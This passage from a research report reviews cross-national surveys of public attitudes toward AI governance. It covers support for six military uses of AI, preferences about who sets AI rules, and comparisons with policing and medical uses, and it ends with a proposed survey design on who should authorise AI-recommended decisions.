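Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety, but note that the Chinese result is not significant. The Indian result is not significant either. Few Indians with little schooling belonged to the online panel, so the researchers gave some of them up to 17 times the weight of an average respondent. This makes the sample more representative but the estimates less precise. Without the weights, the preference for safety is significant in both countries.

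China is also the country where people most prefer government to companies, and the only one where they prefer national to international rules. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, even for warfare. This fits the earlier experiments on drone strikes, in which Americans cared less than the French about approval from abroad. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this reluctance about international rules in the two leading AI powers with findings on trade and environmental politics, where preferences reflect a country's competitive position.

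In Brazil and South Africa, people's preferences about who should set the rules for AI depended on its use. They slightly preferred technology firms to government for workplace AI, but not for AI used in policing or warfare. The workplace results are therefore a misleading guide to who the public wants to write the rules for police AI.

### Six military uses

People may also distinguish between uses within the same field. Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The survey ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026, so the last interviews overlapped with the public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The first column of figures below is a simple average of the nine national averages.

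| Military use of AI | Nine countries | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.27 | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.50 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.47 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.99 | 4.71 | 5.52 |
| Identify potential targets for future air strikes | 5.05 | 4.85 | 4.67 | 5.41 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.92 | 4.83 | 4.45 | 5.40 |
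| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.98 |

Support is similar for the first five uses and clearly lower for the last. It falls by 0.17 points from the least to the most autonomous of the three non-lethal uses, and by 0.54 points across the three lethal ones. People rate finding targets for air strikes nearly the same as jamming enemy radios, which suggests that they don't strongly object to AI helping to kill as long as it doesn't act alone.

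The last use is a system that defends against an attack. Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon to draw more opposition from people who object to lethal autonomy on principle. Even so, only the British average for the defensive system falls below 4, the scale's midpoint.

The survey provides less evidence about human approval than its design suggests. Jungherr and colleagues classify "suggest attack options" as having a human in the loop, but the question describes decision support and doesn't mention anyone approving the attack. The wording mentions a human only for the last use, where it specifies that there isn't one. The results show that people mind when a lethal system acts without a human. They don't show how much more people would accept AI targeting if they read that an officer or a judge had to approve each strike.

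The averages probably also overstate support, because they leave out the about 12% of respondents who rated none of the six uses. These respondents were more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle and saw fewer benefits in AI than those who answered. They gave no ratings mostly because they chose "cannot assess", which 28.5% of respondents in France chose for all six uses. Comparisons between countries are only approximate, because people in some countries give higher ratings to everything. In the conjoint experiment, for instance, Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than others did.

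Small changes in a question's wording may affect responses as much as the use it asks about. In one survey, Americans gave 4.85 out of 7 to AI that would "identify potential targets". A few weeks later, 51% told Quinnipiac they opposed the military using AI to "select" targets, which can mean making the final choice. Wording may not explain the whole difference, because the war with Iran had begun between the surveys and they offered different answer options. But it would be risky to compare support for AI in air strikes from one survey with support for AI in sentencing from another.

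### Whether the same reasons apply

To find out what predicts support, Jungherr and colleagues first combined the six uses into a single score. People one standard deviation above average in seeing benefits from AI scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale than the average person. The same difference in hawkishness (willingness to use military force) went with 0.23 points more support. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy, which the researchers measured partly by asking whether autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms, made almost no difference (−0.02).

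In a separate analysis of the system that destroys enemy units by itself, principled opposition lowered support by 0.17 points, while seeing benefits raised it by 0.74. The belief that AI is useful therefore predicts support for every kind of military AI, but the belief that machines must not decide to kill lowers support mainly for systems that make that decision themselves.

These results suggest that most people who dislike "killer robots" don't extend the objection to software that recommends targets. Campaigners for a drone court, in which a judge would approve AI-recommended strikes, would therefore need another argument, such as the risk of mistakes. But these links are all correlations, and a vivid campaign might persuade people that the two kinds of system are similar.

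The considerations that matter also vary somewhat by country. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI, while in the US and the UK, people who trusted the United States were slightly more supportive. Trust in China made no clear difference anywhere. Nationality accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, and nearly half of that disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's beliefs about AI, force and the world.

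### Why worried people were slightly more supportive

The researchers expected people who see AI as risky to support its military use less. Support was instead 0.13 points higher among people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation above average.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that fear of rivals may be responsible. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may conclude that her country can't safely leave it to its enemies. Alternatively, people who see large risks may simply think AI is powerful. The risk questions were about whether AI would cause mass unemployment, take control of people's lives, help parties manipulate voters and threaten humanity. Only a capable technology could do all that, and such a technology would be useful in a war. People who know more about AI may also be more aware of both its benefits and its risks.

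The statistical method also explains part of this result. The 0.13 points come from comparing people who see equal benefits in AI. Among them, more worried people tend to be slightly more supportive of military AI. Worried people as a group are not necessarily more supportive, since many of them also see fewer benefits.

Some people may also tend to give high ratings to whatever a survey asks. Agreeing with any of the four risk statements meant seeing more risk, and a higher number for any of the six military uses meant more support, so someone who favours high numbers would look both worried and supportive. The same habit could explain why people with more confidence in the international order supported military AI more, which also surprised the researchers. Ipsos removed respondents whose answers were suspiciously uniform, but that wouldn't catch people with a mild form of the habit.

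The three statements that measured principled opposition were worded so that agreement meant stronger opposition. People who tend to agree with every statement would score high on both opposition and support, which would hide part of a real negative link between the two. If this habit is common, principled opposition probably matters more than the figures suggest.

This finding can be reconciled with the conjoint experiment, in which people who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety. People can want strict rules for AI and still want the army to have it, just as people in an earlier American survey wanted both to keep up with rivals and to limit autonomous weapons. The two studies also measured risk differently. Lundgren and Tallberg used one scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", so a person could report more risk only by reporting less opportunity. Jungherr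 and colleagues asked about benefits and risks separately. A high risk score in Lundgren and Tallberg's study is therefore close to a low benefit score in Jungherr and colleagues' study. On that reading, both studies found that people who see little good in AI are warier of it.

### Medicine, policing and permits

According to the research that Biały and colleagues reviewed in 2025, people are more supportive of AI when it seems to add to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical when it seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties, as in surveillance. The reviewers also contrast uses that people associate with care and fairness, such as healthcare and education, with uses they associate with control, such as policing and defence. If the reviewers are right, support should be lower for most of the uses this report covers than for AI in general.

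This explanation treats what AI is used for and how much it decides as one factor. A program that reads scans normally advises a doctor, so people might like it because it is medical or because a doctor makes the final decision. A survey can distinguish these reasons only by varying the use and the AI's autonomy separately. Jungherr and colleagues varied both lethality and autonomy in military uses of AI, and found that support fell most when a system was both lethal and autonomous.

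Few studies allow comparisons between uses. Of the 251 works in the review, 99 dealt with AI in general, 29 with security and 26 with healthcare. The security and healthcare works also differ in their questions, countries and years. More than a quarter of the 251 works were about the United States, and only about a tenth compared countries. Because the preference for safety varies so much between countries, a difference between healthcare and security could partly reflect where researchers studied each.

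The German experiment by Wenzelburger and colleagues avoids most of these problems because it randomly assigned participants to read about either burglary software or skin cancer software. Support was only 0.04 higher for the medical software on a scale from 0 to 1, a much smaller difference than the contrast between medical care and policing would suggest. In both cases, people who trusted the institutions involved were more supportive, so a likely cause of support carried over between uses, as did the level of support.

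However, this software predicts where burglaries will happen, not who will commit them. Germans might react quite differently to software that picks out individuals for the police to watch. Results for one kind of police software may not apply to another, just as results for analysing satellite images don't apply to autonomous weapons.

In the British experiment on visas and parking permits, the same people judged both uses, and accuracy and the right to appeal mattered to them in both. Cost was the exception, because raising the price from £10 to £100 counted against a parking system more than twice as much as against a visa system. People presumably care about value for money in both cases, but £100 is cheap for a work visa and very expensive for a parking permit. Something similar could happen with speed. Two days may be too long to approve a strike on a moving target but is quick for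 deciding a prison term, so people who value speed equally in both cases could still reject a human judge for strikes and want one for sentences.

The preference for human involvement seems to carry over poorly from one use to another. Human involvement hardly affected which visa or parking permit system people chose, but about 87% of Americans in the 2022 drone experiment wanted a human pilot when the pilot and the software were equally likely to kill civilians. The two studies are hard to compare because an official handled every application in the visa and parking study, so no option was fully automated. Still, the difference is what one would expect if people care more about human control when a decision could kill someone.

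Concern for accuracy may carry over best from one use to another, since most Americans in the drone experiment stopped preferring the human pilot once he was more likely to hit civilians. People may therefore want few mistakes in every use, but rank authorisers differently because their view of who makes the fewest mistakes depends on the use.

The preference for AI that advises over AI that decides also seems to carry over from one use to another, since it appears both in Raviv's experiments on civilian decisions and in the survey on military AI. But it doesn't help to determine whether a judge, a minister or an officer should authorise a decision.

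### Why a preferred rule-setter may not be the preferred authoriser

Respondents in the conjoint experiment who chose "government authorities" could have been thinking of a parliament, a ministry, a regulator, a court or the police. For example, two people might both want government to write the rules for facial recognition. One might want a law that limits it to violent crime and requires a judge to approve each search, while the other wants the police to write their own guidelines and a sergeant to approve each search. Both would choose the same proposal, even though their rules would treat the person being searched for very differently.

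The government's relationship to the user of AI also differs between fields. At work, companies use the AI, so a government rule is an outside check. The police and the army are part of the government, so a government rule for them could be self-regulation. If people chose rule-setters mainly for their independence, we would expect them to prefer government most strongly for the workplace, but they preferred it least there.

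One interpretation is that people want whoever runs the system to set the rules, which would count against a drone court. But respondents may not have thought of "government authorities" as the same people who use the drones, and they could not choose an independent domestic body. Support for international rules was strongest in warfare, where they were the only outside check respondents could choose. The experiment can't show which interpretation is right, because its only alternative to government was technology firms.

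Even a clear preference about who should write the rules would not show who people want to approve individual decisions. Writing rules takes time and public debate and has to cover many cases, while approving a strike means judging one target from secret evidence, sometimes within minutes. Someone could want an international treaty to limit AI weapons without wanting foreign diplomats to approve her own army's targets. She could also want a national parliament to regulate AI surveillance and a judge to approve each search, which may be the view of the 46% of Americans who favoured court warrants in ITIF's poll.

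If people choose the familiar body each time, as they may do with warrants, they will want judges for surveillance and sentencing but commanders for war. A survey could test this by telling a random half of respondents that some democracies already use the less familiar arrangement, such as having judges review certain killings. Familiarity would be a likely explanation if hearing this raised support for judges in war much more than a similar statement about commanders raised support for commanders in sentencing.

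Such a survey would ask about three decisions that an AI system has recommended: a strike on a named militant, a tap on a suspect's phone and a longer prison term. For each decision, respondents would rank the same authorisers: a judge, the head of the agency or a commander, the president or a minister, and an independent board. They could also answer that nobody should be able to approve it. The researchers would give the same error rate and the same time to decide for all three, so that people couldn't prefer a commander for strikes merely because they assumed there was no time for a judge. They would count how many people changed their ranking between decisions. To check that answering about one decision hadn't influenced answers about the others, they would also compare rankings across decisions using only the first one each person saw.
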